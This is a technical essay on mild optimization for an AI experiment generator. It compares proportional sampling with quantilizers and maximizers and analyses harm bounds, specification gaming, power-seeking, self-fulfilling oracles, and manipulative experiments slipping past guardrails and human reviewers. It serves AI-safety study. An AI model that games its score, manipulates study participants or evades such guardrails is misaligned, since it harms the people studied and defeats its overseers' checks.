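A quantilizer draws only from the top fraction q of its base distribution. With q = 0.1, the options it keeps had a total base probability of 10%, so each becomes ten times as likely. If an option straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only the part of its probability that fits. So no option's probability rises above 1/q times its base probability.

Let Q(x) be the quantilizer's probability of choosing option x, b(x) the base probability, and c(x) the harm that x would do. The harm can be in any unit, provided that it is never negative. Since Q(x) is at most b(x)/q for every option,

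Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(x) · c(x).

The left side is the expected harm from quantilizing, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from sampling the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as the base, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much.

The proof covers every kind of harm, including kinds no one has thought of. It also holds when the scores are wrong, because wrong scores change which options the quantilizer keeps but not how far it can raise their probabilities.

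Taylor also proved that no other rule has a higher expected score under the same guarantee. A rule that satisfies the guarantee cannot make any option more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, because all the harm might lie in that option. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within that limit because it gives the top option as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

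### The same guarantee for proportional sampling

Write Ī for the mean information gain under the base distribution, Σ b(x) · I(x). The proportional sampler chooses experiment x with probability

P(x) = b(x) · I(x) / Ī.

The rule therefore multiplies each experiment's base probability by I(x)/Ī. The largest of these factors, the *multiplier*, is that of the most informative experiment, and it equals the maximum gain divided by the mean gain. By the same proof as before, expected harm is at most the multiplier times the base's expected harm. A quantilizer with q equal to the mean gain divided by the maximum gain has the same guarantee.

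In the three-experiment example, the mean gain is 0.52 bits and the maximum is 1 bit, so the multiplier is 1.92, which corresponds to a quantilizer with q = 0.52. In the dose example, the multiplier is 1.59. If doses above 9 are lethal, a uniform base picks one 10% of the time, so the sampler is guaranteed to pick one at most 15.9% of the time. It actually picks one 15.5% of the time, which is close to the limit because the lethal doses are also the most informative.

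The guarantee still holds if estimated gains replace true ones. In the earlier example, where 100 of the 10,000 experiments were overestimated by 2 bits, the mean estimate was 1.02 bits, so the multiplier was 2.94. If experiments are sampled in proportion to gain raised to the power β, the multiplier is the largest of these powers divided by their mean. At β = 8, it is 4.8 in the dose example and 98.5 in the overestimation example, where the guarantee becomes almost worthless.

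The multiplier describes the worst case. The exact expected harm under proportional sampling is

Σ P(x) · c(x) = Σ b(x) · c(x) + Cov(c, I) / Ī,

where Cov(c, I) is the covariance of harm and information gain under the base distribution. It is positive if the more informative experiments tend to be more harmful. If harm has nothing to do with information, the covariance is zero and the sampler does no more harm than the base. If the informative experiments tend to be safer, it does less.

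The multiplier also depends on the other experiments on the list. Adding ninety-nine experiments as weak as C reduces the mean gain to 0.043 bits, so the multiplier rises to 23. The sampler still picks A less often than it did from the short list, because A's base probability falls from a third to about 1%. The limit on harm depends on both the multiplier and the base probability, so a high multiplier isn't alarming in itself.

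### What each rule gains under the same limit

The table compares the rules on the three-experiment example with a uniform base.

| Rule | Multiplier | A | B | C | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.520 |
| Proportional sampler | 1.92 | 64.1% | 34.0% | 1.9% | 0.822 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.52 | 1.92 | 64.1% | 35.9% | 0% | 0.832 |
| Maximizer | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

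The quantilizer picks A exactly as often as the sampler, but it moves the sampler's 1.9% probability of picking C to B. By Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, the quantilizer can never do worse than the sampler under the same limit. The difference here is only 0.01 bits, but it can be larger. In the dose example, the matching quantilizer draws uniformly from doses above 3.7 and gains 2.74 bits on average, compared with the sampler's 2.55. With ninety-nine extra weak experiments, the quantilizer gains 0.36 bits on average and the sampler 0.31.

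In exchange for this loss, the sampler doesn't need a threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of how to choose the acceptable level of risk for a quantilizer, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold. The proportional sampler's multiplier follows from the scores, so nobody has to set it, but nobody controls it either. One wildly overestimated experiment can raise it, whereas a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores and its multiplier never exceeds 1/q.

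Proportional sampling also gives every experiment with a positive gain some chance of being chosen, whereas a quantilizer never draws anything below its cut-off. Keeping the lower-ranked experiments is useful if the top ones turn out to be unsafe or unaffordable, or if an experiment that seems weak would reveal a missing theory.

Proportional samplers also have an established training method, while a researcher writing in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. The reference entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. One could try to train a GFlowNet to sample from a quantilizer's distribution by setting the reward to b(x) above the cut-off and zero below it. But one would first have to find the cut-off, trajectory balance doesn't allow zero rewards, and a reward with a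 sudden step gives the network little information about which rejected designs were nearly good enough.

When the multiplier is small, neither rule needs special training. A computer can draw an experiment from the base distribution, accept it with probability I(x) divided by the maximum gain, and otherwise draw again. The accepted experiments follow the proportional distribution exactly, and the average number of draws equals the multiplier. That average is about two in the three-experiment example and 23 with the ninety-nine extra experiments. To approximate a quantilizer, the computer can draw N experiments and keep the one with the highest score, which raises no experiment's probability above N times its base probability.

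### Starting from a trusted base

A guarantee that harm will be at most twice the base's harm is only reassuring if the base does little harm. Taylor suggests a base that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. If one in a million of the trials that scientists run would kill a patient, a multiplier of 1.92 would raise this to at most 1.92 in a million. A GFlowNet's default base is uniform over every design that its steps can build, regardless of what scientists consider acceptable. If 30% of those designs were lethal, the same multiplier would allow up to 58%. A multiplier of 23 would put the limit above 100%, so the guarantee would not rule out any level of harm.

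*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even though nobody has inspected each apple, but only because most of them are good. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from.

Developers who have such a distribution can include it in the target by using b(x) · I(x) as the reward. A protocol that is a tenth as likely as another under b(x) must then be ten times as informative to have the same chance of selection. If b(x) comes from a language model trained on real protocols, it is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. If developers add a small constant δ to keep rewards above zero, they have to put it inside the product, as b(x) · (I(x) + δ). Otherwise the constant brings back some of the uniform base.

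Suppose scientists run experiment A 1% of the time, B 49% and C 50%. The sampler then picks A 3.5% of the time, B 91.4% and C 5.1%. The mean gain is 0.285 bits, and the multiplier is 3.5. Because Z is the sum of b(x) · I(x), a correctly trained GFlowNet would learn 0.285 as its Z. The developers could then calculate the multiplier by dividing the maximum gain by Z. However, if the network had missed part of the target, the learned Z could be too low and the network's actual probabilities could exceed the calculated limit.

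The developers must also sample from this target. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a system maximizing a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour still chooses a single action. If the actions form a continuous range, each has a base probability of zero, so the multiplier is infinite and the possible harm has no limit.

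In its account of Taylor's paper, MIRI notes two weaknesses that remain even with a trusted base. The first arises when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The guarantee lets harm grow up to a fixed multiple of the base's harm, but it doesn't ensure that benefits grow too. If a typical trial saves ten lives and takes one, a rule with a multiplier of 5 could take up to five lives per trial while saving fewer than ten.

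The second concerns repeated choices. Harm from single experiments adds up, so ten proportional draws with a multiplier of 1.92 do at most 1.92 times as much expected harm as ten draws from the base. But some harm comes only from a particular combination, such as ten experiments that are harmless individually but together show how to make a toxin. The multiplier for a particular sequence of ten is 1.92¹⁰, or nearly 700. Choosing the best of several draws also raises the multiplier.

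### When the score leaves out benefits as well as harms

The guarantee treats everything missing from the score as harm. Carey examined what happens when the missing part can also be good. He divided an action's true value into the score and a hidden part, and assumed that human demonstrations lose no more than k on average through the hidden part. He then worked out which strategy has the best guaranteed value:

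- If the hidden part can be extremely bad but never better than some fixed amount, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. When that amount is zero, the guarantee is the expected score minus k/q.
- If the hidden part can be extremely good but its losses have a limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or imitating the demonstrations.
- If the hidden part can be extremely good or extremely bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

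The third result holds even though imitation includes the demonstrators' mistakes, because any other rule makes some actions rarer, and those actions might have been preventing disasters. For example, a hospital's routine safety checks usually confirm what everyone expects, so they have low information gain. A proportional sampler would run fewer of them than the staff do, and no multiplier limits the harm from omitting them.

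In the first case with no hidden benefits, the proportional sampler guarantees its expected gain minus k times its multiplier. Suppose k is 0.3 bits, meaning a laboratory values the average hidden harm from a uniform choice among the three experiments at that amount. Uniform choice then guarantees 0.22 bits, the maximizer 0.10 bits, and the proportional sampler 0.245 bits. A quantilizer guarantees 0.255 bits with q = 0.52, and 0.32 bits with q = 2/3, where it chooses equally between A and B. A laboratory that knows roughly how dangerous its base distribution is can therefore do better by choosing q than by accepting the multiplier that comes with proportional sampling.

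### Carey's three tests

Carey also built three simulated tasks in which the score differs from what the designer wants. In the first, a car in a valley should reach the finish quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right. In the second, a simulated robot should travel forward without falling, but the score rewards leaning forward. The third is a pinball game with the usual score, but the designer doesn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers.

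For each task, Carey trained an agent to maximize the score, an imitator on all the human demonstrations, and quantilizers on only the highest-scoring ones. The car task had 901 demonstrations, the robot task had 3,835 and pinball had 380.

All three maximizers exploited the score. The car waited on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers on every task. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, and only when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the hidden part could never be positive and Taylor's guarantee therefore applied.

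So the experiments support staying close to human behaviour more than they support selecting the best of it. They don't test the guarantee exactly, because each quantilizer was a neural network that only approximated the correct distribution. Carey also didn't test a rule that weighted demonstrations in proportion to their score, which would have been closer to proportional sampling.

### Does extra ability always bring extra danger?

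*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to the model that supplies the base distribution. A language model that imitates human researchers might be about as safe as a person, but also only about as capable. Drawing many outputs and keeping the best produces better work, but that work is less typical of humans, so there is less reason to trust it. In the extreme, the model might imitate a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a brilliant biologist. The extra capability also takes a lot of computation, since finding a one-in-1,024 output requires about 1,024 samples and provides only ten bits of optimization.

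One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search freely for a high score, and don't have to be safer than the model they start from. The commenter considers an unsafe base distribution a bigger problem than the loss of safety from selection.

The covariance formula shows that the objection applies when ability and danger rise together. This happens if the informative experiments are also the harmful ones, as with high doses, but not if the extra information comes from better controls or more precise instruments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the usual argument for limited optimization, which is that cheating takes more optimization pressure to find than the intended behaviour does. The paper also says that limiting optimization would probably reduce performance too much. The argument is plausible for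 an elaborate scheme to deceive an estimator, but weak for a lethal dose, because a system can find one by raising a single number.

In practice, people may also give up the limit gradually. *Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting a quantilizer's risk setting seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. The exponent β poses a similar risk, since a developer might see no accident until it was already too high.

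### Learned imitators in unfamiliar situations

The guarantee compares the sampler with its base, but a base that models human behaviour may differ from real humans in dangerous ways. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied systems that pursue a reward but are penalized for diverging from an imitator. Their analysis also applies to proportional sampling, because the distribution b(x) · I(x)/Z maximizes an objective of the same kind, the average logarithm of the gain minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base.

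Suppose a careful research team would never coach a patient. An imitator based on only some of the team's work can't rule out coaching, so it might give it a probability of one in a thousand. A sampler with a multiplier of 1.92 could then propose coaching up to 1.92 times in a thousand, which is within its limit relative to the imitator even though the real team would never do it.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computer program that could explain the humans' actions and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program predicts that the humans will behave normally until some new event happens, and will then do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event, it makes the same predictions as an ordinary model of the humans, so the data can't count against it relative to that model. If the event and the reward are simple to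 describe, the program is short and keeps a meaningful probability. A reward-seeking agent can then wait for the event and follow a nearly optimal policy while diverging only slightly from the imitator.

More training data hardly helps. The result fails only if every new event is complicated to describe, but the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The same researchers also trained the language model Mixtral with rewards and a penalty for diverging from its original predictions. They found that it exploited the original model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, and they call the results bad but not catastrophic.

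A small multiplier offers some protection here. Suppose the dangerous program would take 20 bits to add, so the imitator gives it a probability of about one in a million. One draw with a multiplier of 1.92 raises this to at most about two in a million. The reward-seeking agent does far worse because it has a divergence budget for its whole lifetime and can use it all on one plan. A series of experiments could also use up 20 bits, since each draw can contribute up to 0.94 bits (log₂ 1.92). But the proportional sampler scores each experiment separately, so it has no incentive to wait for a particular event or save its budget for one.

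As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain. When choosing experiments, it could refer an unfamiliar protocol to a scientist instead of giving it a small probability. The ideal version would need an impossible amount of computation, and they say there is currently no way to test the idea in practice.

### Errors with no upper limit

A penalty on divergence can also fail because a few scores are enormously wrong. Suppose the errors are *heavy-tailed*, with a 1/s² chance that an option's score is too high by more than s, for any s above 1. Options overrated by more than a million then have a base probability of 10⁻¹². Moving 0.1% of the probability to them raises the average score by at least 1,000, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence increases by only about 0.03 bits. A system that maximizes the average score minus this penalty will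 shift the probability this way, even if those options are useless or harmful.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats serious error as normal. It argues that no system can meet its objective perfectly, because every system makes approximation, estimation and optimization errors. Under strong optimization, the developer's real benefit would then plausibly start to fall as the score rises, and could fall without limit. The paper concludes that limiting optimization would contain the risk.

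True information gain has a limit, which gives experiment designers an advantage here. It can't exceed the current uncertainty about the theories, or the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, so an estimate above 1 bit for a yes-or-no experiment must be wrong. Developers should enforce this limit, since a network doesn't do so automatically. If 10,000 yes-or-no experiments are each worth 1 bit and the estimator overestimates only one of them, at a million bits, a proportional sampler picks that one 99% of the time. Capping the estimates at 1 bit reduces this to one draw in 10,000.

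*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that bounded errors limit a maximizer's losses too. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the maximizer's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the estimator can rate the chosen option at most ε too high and the best one at most ε too low. The paper stresses that the error must be small for every possible option, including the unusual ones that optimization tends to find, and that the result doesn't establish safety if the score omits something critical. A cap of 1 bit therefore limits how much information a maximizer can lose, but not how many patients an experiment can injure.

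### The tendency towards power

The last objection is that a rule can favour power without maximizing anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. The player can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and a maximizer chooses survival in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require it. Survival is a form of power here because it keeps more outcomes available.

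A proportional sampler with a uniform base has the same tendency. It dies two times in three when death scores 10, one time in three when death scores 5, and never when death scores 0. Survival is therefore more likely than death in the same four orders. The average chance of survival is two thirds, as it is for the maximizer and for a uniform choice, so weaker optimization doesn't weaken the tendency in this example.

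Turner and Tadepalli's condition is *retargetability*, which roughly means that swapping the scores of different outcomes can redirect the choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. They prove that any decision rule determined by the expected utility of outcomes meets this condition. That would include quantilizers and proportional samplers that choose among outcomes from a uniform base. A rule that makes the same choice whatever the scores does not meet it. A rule with an uneven trusted base may not meet it either, because the choice also depends on the base. If the base gave death a 98% probability and each fruit 1%, the proportional sampler would favour death in four of the six orders.

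The theorem applies to most ways of assigning scores, so it doesn't show that information gain in particular leads to seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli also consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, and an experiment generator acts by choosing descriptions of experiments. But larger studies have higher information gain. If n patients each receive a dose of 1 in the earlier drug model, the gain is ½ log₂(1 + n), or 1.7 bits for ten patients and 5.0 bits for a thousand. The proportional sampler would therefore be nearly three times as likely to choose the larger trial, although it takes a hundred times as many patients. A base built from the sizes of real trials, or a reward that accounts for cost, would counteract this bias.

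A related worry is that a mild optimizer might build a stronger one. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or creates a new agent. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution. But training a reward-maximizing agent is an ordinary step in the protocols that AI researchers write, so a generator that proposes AI experiments using those protocols as its base would suggest it often.

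## Screening and drawing: whether manipulative experiments still get through

The multiplier limits the average harm that a sampler adds, but it doesn't show how often a laboratory would run a manipulative experiment. That depends on how many such experiments are on the list, how highly they score and what people do with the proposals.

### How manipulation raises the score

A design can raise its information gain by making the outcome harder to predict now, or easier to predict once the true theory is known.

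Controlling people can make outcomes easier to predict. In experiment B, each theory assigns 90% probability to its more likely result. Suppose the other 10% comes from volunteers who skip doses. If staff locked the volunteers in a ward and watched them swallow every pill, the 90% might rise to 99%, and the information gain would rise from 0.531 to 0.919 bits. The extra information is real, so even a perfect estimator would score the locked ward higher. Ordinary trials also control people, such as by asking them to fast before a blood test, and the score doesn't depend on whether they agreed.

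An experiment can also influence the source of its data, for example by coaching patients, as in the earlier pain study. Coaching adds no true information, so the design scores well only if the estimator's model leaves out the effect of coaching. Other designs may exploit a fault in the estimator itself, for instance by including a phrase that it wrongly associates with precise measurements.

The formula also assumes that an experiment can't change which theory is true. This is safe for a law of physics, but not for a fact about a person. Suppose researchers want to know whether a patient will still be taking her medicine in a month, and they put the chance at 50%. Paying her a large sum to take it would remove most of that one bit of uncertainty without revealing what she would have done otherwise. An estimator that compared only the uncertainty before and after would give the payment a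 high score.

Manipulative experiments can arise without anyone intending them. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large and varied search space is bound to contain some options that work like an adversary's strategy, and that these options are hard to notice while the search is weak.

### Agents that seek knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an idealized agent that needs no rewards from a teacher and aims only to explore its world as fully as possible. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) then compared this kind of agent with three others in a world with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them.

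They argue that the other three would use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent would make it display the maximum reward, and an agent with a fixed goal would make it show that the goal had been reached. An agent that seeks correct predictions would feed itself a predictable sequence and stop seeing the real world. The knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box consistently, because it can learn little from observations it has faked, beyond the fact that the box exists. These are informal arguments about agents with unlimited computing power, and the one about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly applies only to a version that already knows its environment.

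The result is partly reassuring because an experiment generator gains nothing by faking data if its score is the true information gain and the model includes the faking. Rewarding accurate predictions would be riskier. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI that maximized its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

The definition of knowledge matters, however. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes two versions of the agent that seek observations they consider improbable. This amounts to seeking knowledge in a world without chance, but if there is chance, such an agent might toss coins forever, because any long series of results is improbable. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed a version for worlds with chance and showed that it doesn't count noise as information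 and avoids traps it could never escape.

None of this protects the people being studied. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critique of Elon Musk's idea of making AI safe by making it "maximally curious", points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also destroy the solar system to be certain of knowing every fact about what was left. These examples involve a powerful agent that maximizes its knowledge. A sampler that proposes single experiments is much weaker, but its score also leaves out harm to the people in them.

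### Predictions that change the result

A proposal can also influence its own outcome. If it includes a predicted result, staff who read the prediction may look harder for that result. Researchers have studied this problem in *oracles*, which are AI systems that only answer questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated an oracle that predicts company profits. Publishing a prediction changes the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for matching the profit after publication would predict 10.5, because that prediction makes itself true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The prediction would be perfectly accurate, but it would also raise the profit by 75%.

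Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only on rare occasions when an automatic system hides its answer from everyone and later checks it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to influence events, because what happens after people read an answer no longer affects the reward. In the simulation, the oracle learned to predict the profits in the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its published predictions remained wrong. The method also requires real tests, because an oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if someone tries it in the hidden cases.

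Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a prediction about a world where nobody reads it describes the wrong world once somebody does. He is less worried that the answer influences people than that the oracle can choose how to influence them. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will react to the answer. Predictions of 10% and 90% would each prove accurate once investors reacted, so an oracle that picks one is making a decision about her future. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so that it has no such choice to make.

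Drawing experiments by lottery also takes the final choice away from the AI, but the AI's scores still set the odds. The AI can have more influence if it writes proposals freely. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may pick words that make its answer come true. Developers can reduce this freedom by having the generator fill in a form that leaves out the predicted result.

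*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a way to test whether a model prefers self-fulfilling answers. The testers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it says, ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, and check whether its answers favour simple experiments. An experiment with a near-certain result is easy to predict but has almost no information gain. A generator that scores experiments by information gain should therefore tend to avoid such experiments, so this test could miss the manipulations the generator favours.

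### Ten manipulative experiments among ten thousand

Suppose a list contains 10,000 ordinary experiments with estimated gains of 1 bit each and 10 manipulative ones with estimated gains of 5 bits each. The maximizer always picks a manipulative experiment. The proportional sampler gives the manipulative experiments a combined weight of 50 and the ordinary ones 10,000, so it picks a manipulative one in about 0.5% of draws (50/10,050). A uniform sampler would pick one in about 0.1% of draws.

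The sampler makes each manipulative experiment about five times as likely as a uniform choice would. It is much safer than the maximizer here only because manipulative experiments are rare. If there were 2,000 of them, it would pick one half the time, and if there were 10,000, it would pick one 83% of the time.

A list could easily contain that many if most were trivial variations on a few ideas. Ten ways of coaching patients become 10,000 designs if each has 1,000 versions that differ only in the wording of a leaflet or the day of the interview. If developers could recognize the versions of each as duplicates and divide one design's weight among them, the figure would fall back to 0.5%. But they would have to group the designs by what they do to the patients, and a generator could produce variations that no grouping rule covered.

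Raising the exponent β can undo the protection even if the list of experiments stays the same. With the original 10 manipulative experiments, the sampler picks one half the time when β is about 4.3. At β = 8, each has a weight of 390,625, and the sampler picks one 99.7% of the time. Even if the list had only one manipulative experiment, the sampler would pick it 97.5% of the time at that β.

### Adding a guardrail

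Suppose a guardrail checks every design, passes all the ordinary ones and catches each manipulative one with 95% probability, independently of the others. It catches all 10 with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, at least one gets through and the maximizer picks one.

On average, 0.5 manipulative experiments survive the guardrail, with a total weight of 2.5 against 10,000 for the ordinary ones, so the sampler picks a survivor in about 0.025% of draws. The guardrail makes the sampler 20 times safer but the maximizer only 2.5 times safer. To bring the maximizer to 0.025%, the guardrail would have to miss each manipulative experiment no more than about once in 40,000 times.

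The difference arises because the maximizer will pick a manipulative experiment if even one gets past the guardrail, while the sampler's risk depends on the share of the total weight that the surviving manipulative experiments hold. Suppose the list were a hundred times as long, with a million ordinary experiments and 1,000 manipulative ones. The guardrail would almost certainly miss at least one, so the maximizer would almost always pick a manipulative experiment. The sampler's chance of picking one would still be 0.025%.

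| Manipulative experiments | What the guardrail misses | Maximizer picks one | Sampler picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No guardrail | 100% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Each with a 5% chance, independently | 40% | 0.025% |
| 10 | All of them with a 5% chance, otherwise none | 5% | 0.025% |
| 10 | All of them | 100% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | No guardrail | 100% | 83% |
| 10,000 | Each with a 5% chance, independently | 100% | 20% |
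| 10,000 | All of them | 100% | 83% |

In the third row, all 10 designs use the same trick, so the guardrail either detects it in all of them or misses it in all of them. This correlation helps the maximizer, because there are fewer separate chances of a miss. The sampler's average risk doesn't change, but it is concentrated in the one case in twenty where the guardrail misses all 10 designs.

Screening works less well if the guardrail's mistakes are correlated with the estimator's. They could be, because Scientist AI would supply both the probabilities behind the score and the estimate of harm. If it wrongly believed that coaching is harmless and makes patients' answers more accurate, that one error would raise the score of every coaching study and let those studies past the guardrail. A guardrail that catches 95% of manipulative designs overall could then miss all of those with the highest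 scores. The sampler would still limit them to 0.5% of draws, as long as they were rare.

The two measures make up for each other's weaknesses. The sampler would often draw a trick that has thousands of versions, but a guardrail that detects the trick can reject them. The sampler seldom draws a rare trick, even one that nobody has thought of. Neither measure stops a trick that is both common and undetected, as in the last row. A high exponent also removes the sampler's contribution. At β = 8, with 10 manipulative experiments that the guardrail misses independently of one another, the sampler picks one that got through 39% of the time, almost as often as the maximizer.

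### Choosing the best of many proposals

Scientists may ask for many proposals before deciding what to run. Without a guardrail, each draw has a 0.5% chance of being manipulative, so the chance that at least one of 200 independent draws is manipulative is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. If the scientists then run the highest-scoring proposal, a practice called *best-of-n selection*, they will run a manipulative one whenever the draws include one.

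| Proposals to choose from | Chance of running a manipulative one, no guardrail | With the guardrail and independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.25% |
| 200 | 63% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 18% |

As the number of proposals grows, the last column approaches 40%, the same as for a maximizer with a guardrail. This can happen without any change to the sampler. For example, a laboratory might start with one proposal a week, find some of them dull, and ask for more to choose from.

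Human review helps, but a longer list of proposals can cancel its benefit. Suppose a scientist recognizes 90% of the manipulative proposals she reads and runs the highest-scoring one she hasn't rejected. With 10 proposals and no guardrail, she runs a manipulative experiment 0.5% of the time, the same as if she had run a single draw without reading it. If she instead reads the proposals in the order they were drawn and runs the first one she doesn't reject, that chance falls to about 0.05%, however many proposals are available.

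A reviewer could also check proposals with unusually high scores more closely instead of choosing by score alone. In this example, a good enough check would expose every manipulative proposal. On a real list, some of the highest scores would belong to important experiments, so the reviewer couldn't reject a proposal just because it scored high.

If she chooses by something other than the score, she avoids this form of selection but can introduce another. For example, if she prefers the most persuasive proposals, a design that succeeds by influencing people may have an advantage with her too. *Embedded Agency* discusses an extreme case, in which an AI meant to satisfy human preferences gives people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

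### Repeated rounds and research programmes

A laboratory that runs one draw a week, without comparing scores, would still have a 63% chance of running at least one manipulative experiment in 200 weeks if the odds on each draw stayed the same. But the odds are likely to get worse, because ordinary experiments become less informative as the laboratory learns. If their gains fall to 0.1 bits while a fault in the estimator keeps the manipulative ones at 5 bits, the sampler picks a manipulative experiment in 4.8% of draws. If ordinary gains fall to 0.01 bits, it does so in a third of draws.

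Developers can counter this by capping every estimate at the current uncertainty about the theories. If the ordinary gains are 0.1 bits and only half a bit of uncertainty remains, the cap brings the figure back to 0.5%. But a manipulated result can make the AI wrongly confident in one theory, which it then uses to score the next round.

Bengio and colleagues would give Scientist AI no memory between queries, which makes it harder for the system to carry out a plan over several rounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a similar reason for rewarding an oracle one answer at a time. An oracle rewarded for a whole series of answers could give ones that are each safe but dangerous in combination.

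Independent draws can still produce a dangerous combination by chance, but any particular combination is unlikely. If two ordinary experiments on the list are harmless separately but manipulative together, the chance of drawing both in two draws is about one in 50 million.

A generator could instead sample whole research programmes, such as sequences of ten experiments, in proportion to their total gain. On the original list, an ordinary programme scores 10 bits, and replacing one of its experiments with a manipulative one raises the score only to 14. If each programme can contain any ten experiments in any order, about 1.4% of draws include a manipulative experiment. Ten experiments drawn separately would include one 4.9% of the time. Sampling programmes is safer in this respect because the nine ordinary experiments make the manipulative one's extra gain a smaller share of the total.

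But sampling whole programmes can also favour preparatory steps. Suppose the 10 unusual designs reveal nothing themselves but make every later experiment yield 5 bits, perhaps by persuading volunteers to accept constant surveillance. A sampler of single experiments would never draw one of these designs, because its gain is zero. A programme that begins with one scores 45 bits, so about 0.45% of sampled programmes would start that way, and a maximizer over programmes would always choose one. Ring and Orseau's agent would have the same incentive, since it values knowledge at a distant time instead of after the next step.

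To check whether such programmes deserve their scores, a laboratory could adapt a suggestion from Armstrong and O'Rourke. When an oracle recommends a research project, they would fund it alongside one picked at random and compare the results. A laboratory using a generator could compare its programme with one drawn from the base distribution. The comparison would reveal inflated scores only if the judges used evidence that the programme being tested couldn't influence.

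### Maximizing under a harm limit

*Safe active learning* deals with danger more directly, by estimating the harm of each possible measurement as well as its information gain. It discards measurements whose chance of harm is above a set limit, picks the most informative of the rest, and updates both estimates after each result. It usually starts from a few settings known to be safe and expands the allowed range as it learns. The maximizer with a guardrail is a simple version of this method without the learning.

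When harm is easy to model, maximizing information gain within a harm limit can work better than proportional sampling. In the earlier example with doses from 0 to 10, suppose the harm model correctly allows doses up to 6. The constrained maximizer always picks 6 and gains 2.60 bits. The proportional sampler without a limit gains 2.55 bits on average, but it exceeds 6 in 57% of draws.

Maximizing under a limit often picks an option at the boundary, where a small error in the harm model matters most. If doses above 5.5 were harmful, the constrained maximizer would pick a harmful dose every time until a bad result corrected the model. A proportional sampler with the same limit of 6 would pick one in 14% of draws, but it would gain only 1.93 bits on average.

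The harm model can correct itself most safely when warning signs appear before serious damage, such as mild side effects that grow with the dose. Manipulation may give no such signs, because coached answers look like the result of a well-run trial. Running more of these experiments therefore wouldn't teach the model to exclude them. Someone has to define manipulation beforehand and look for it with separate evidence, for example by interviewing the patients independently. If those checks missed a rare kind of manipulation, sampling within the harm limit would reduce how often the laboratory ran it.

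## Measuring the loss in scientific efficiency

If the estimates of information gain are accurate, sampling experiments in proportion to those estimates yields less expected information from the next experiment than choosing the experiment with the highest estimate, unless all the informative experiments have the same expected gain. The size of the loss depends on how the gains are spread across the candidate experiments.

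### The average gain from one draw

The earlier formula for the average estimate of the sampler's pick, mean + variance / mean, also gives its expected gain when the estimates are accurate. With a uniform base distribution, it can be written as

expected gain = Ī · (1 + CV²),

where Ī is the mean gain and CV, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation of the gains divided by their mean. For any other base distribution, the formula still holds if the mean and variance are weighted by the base probabilities.

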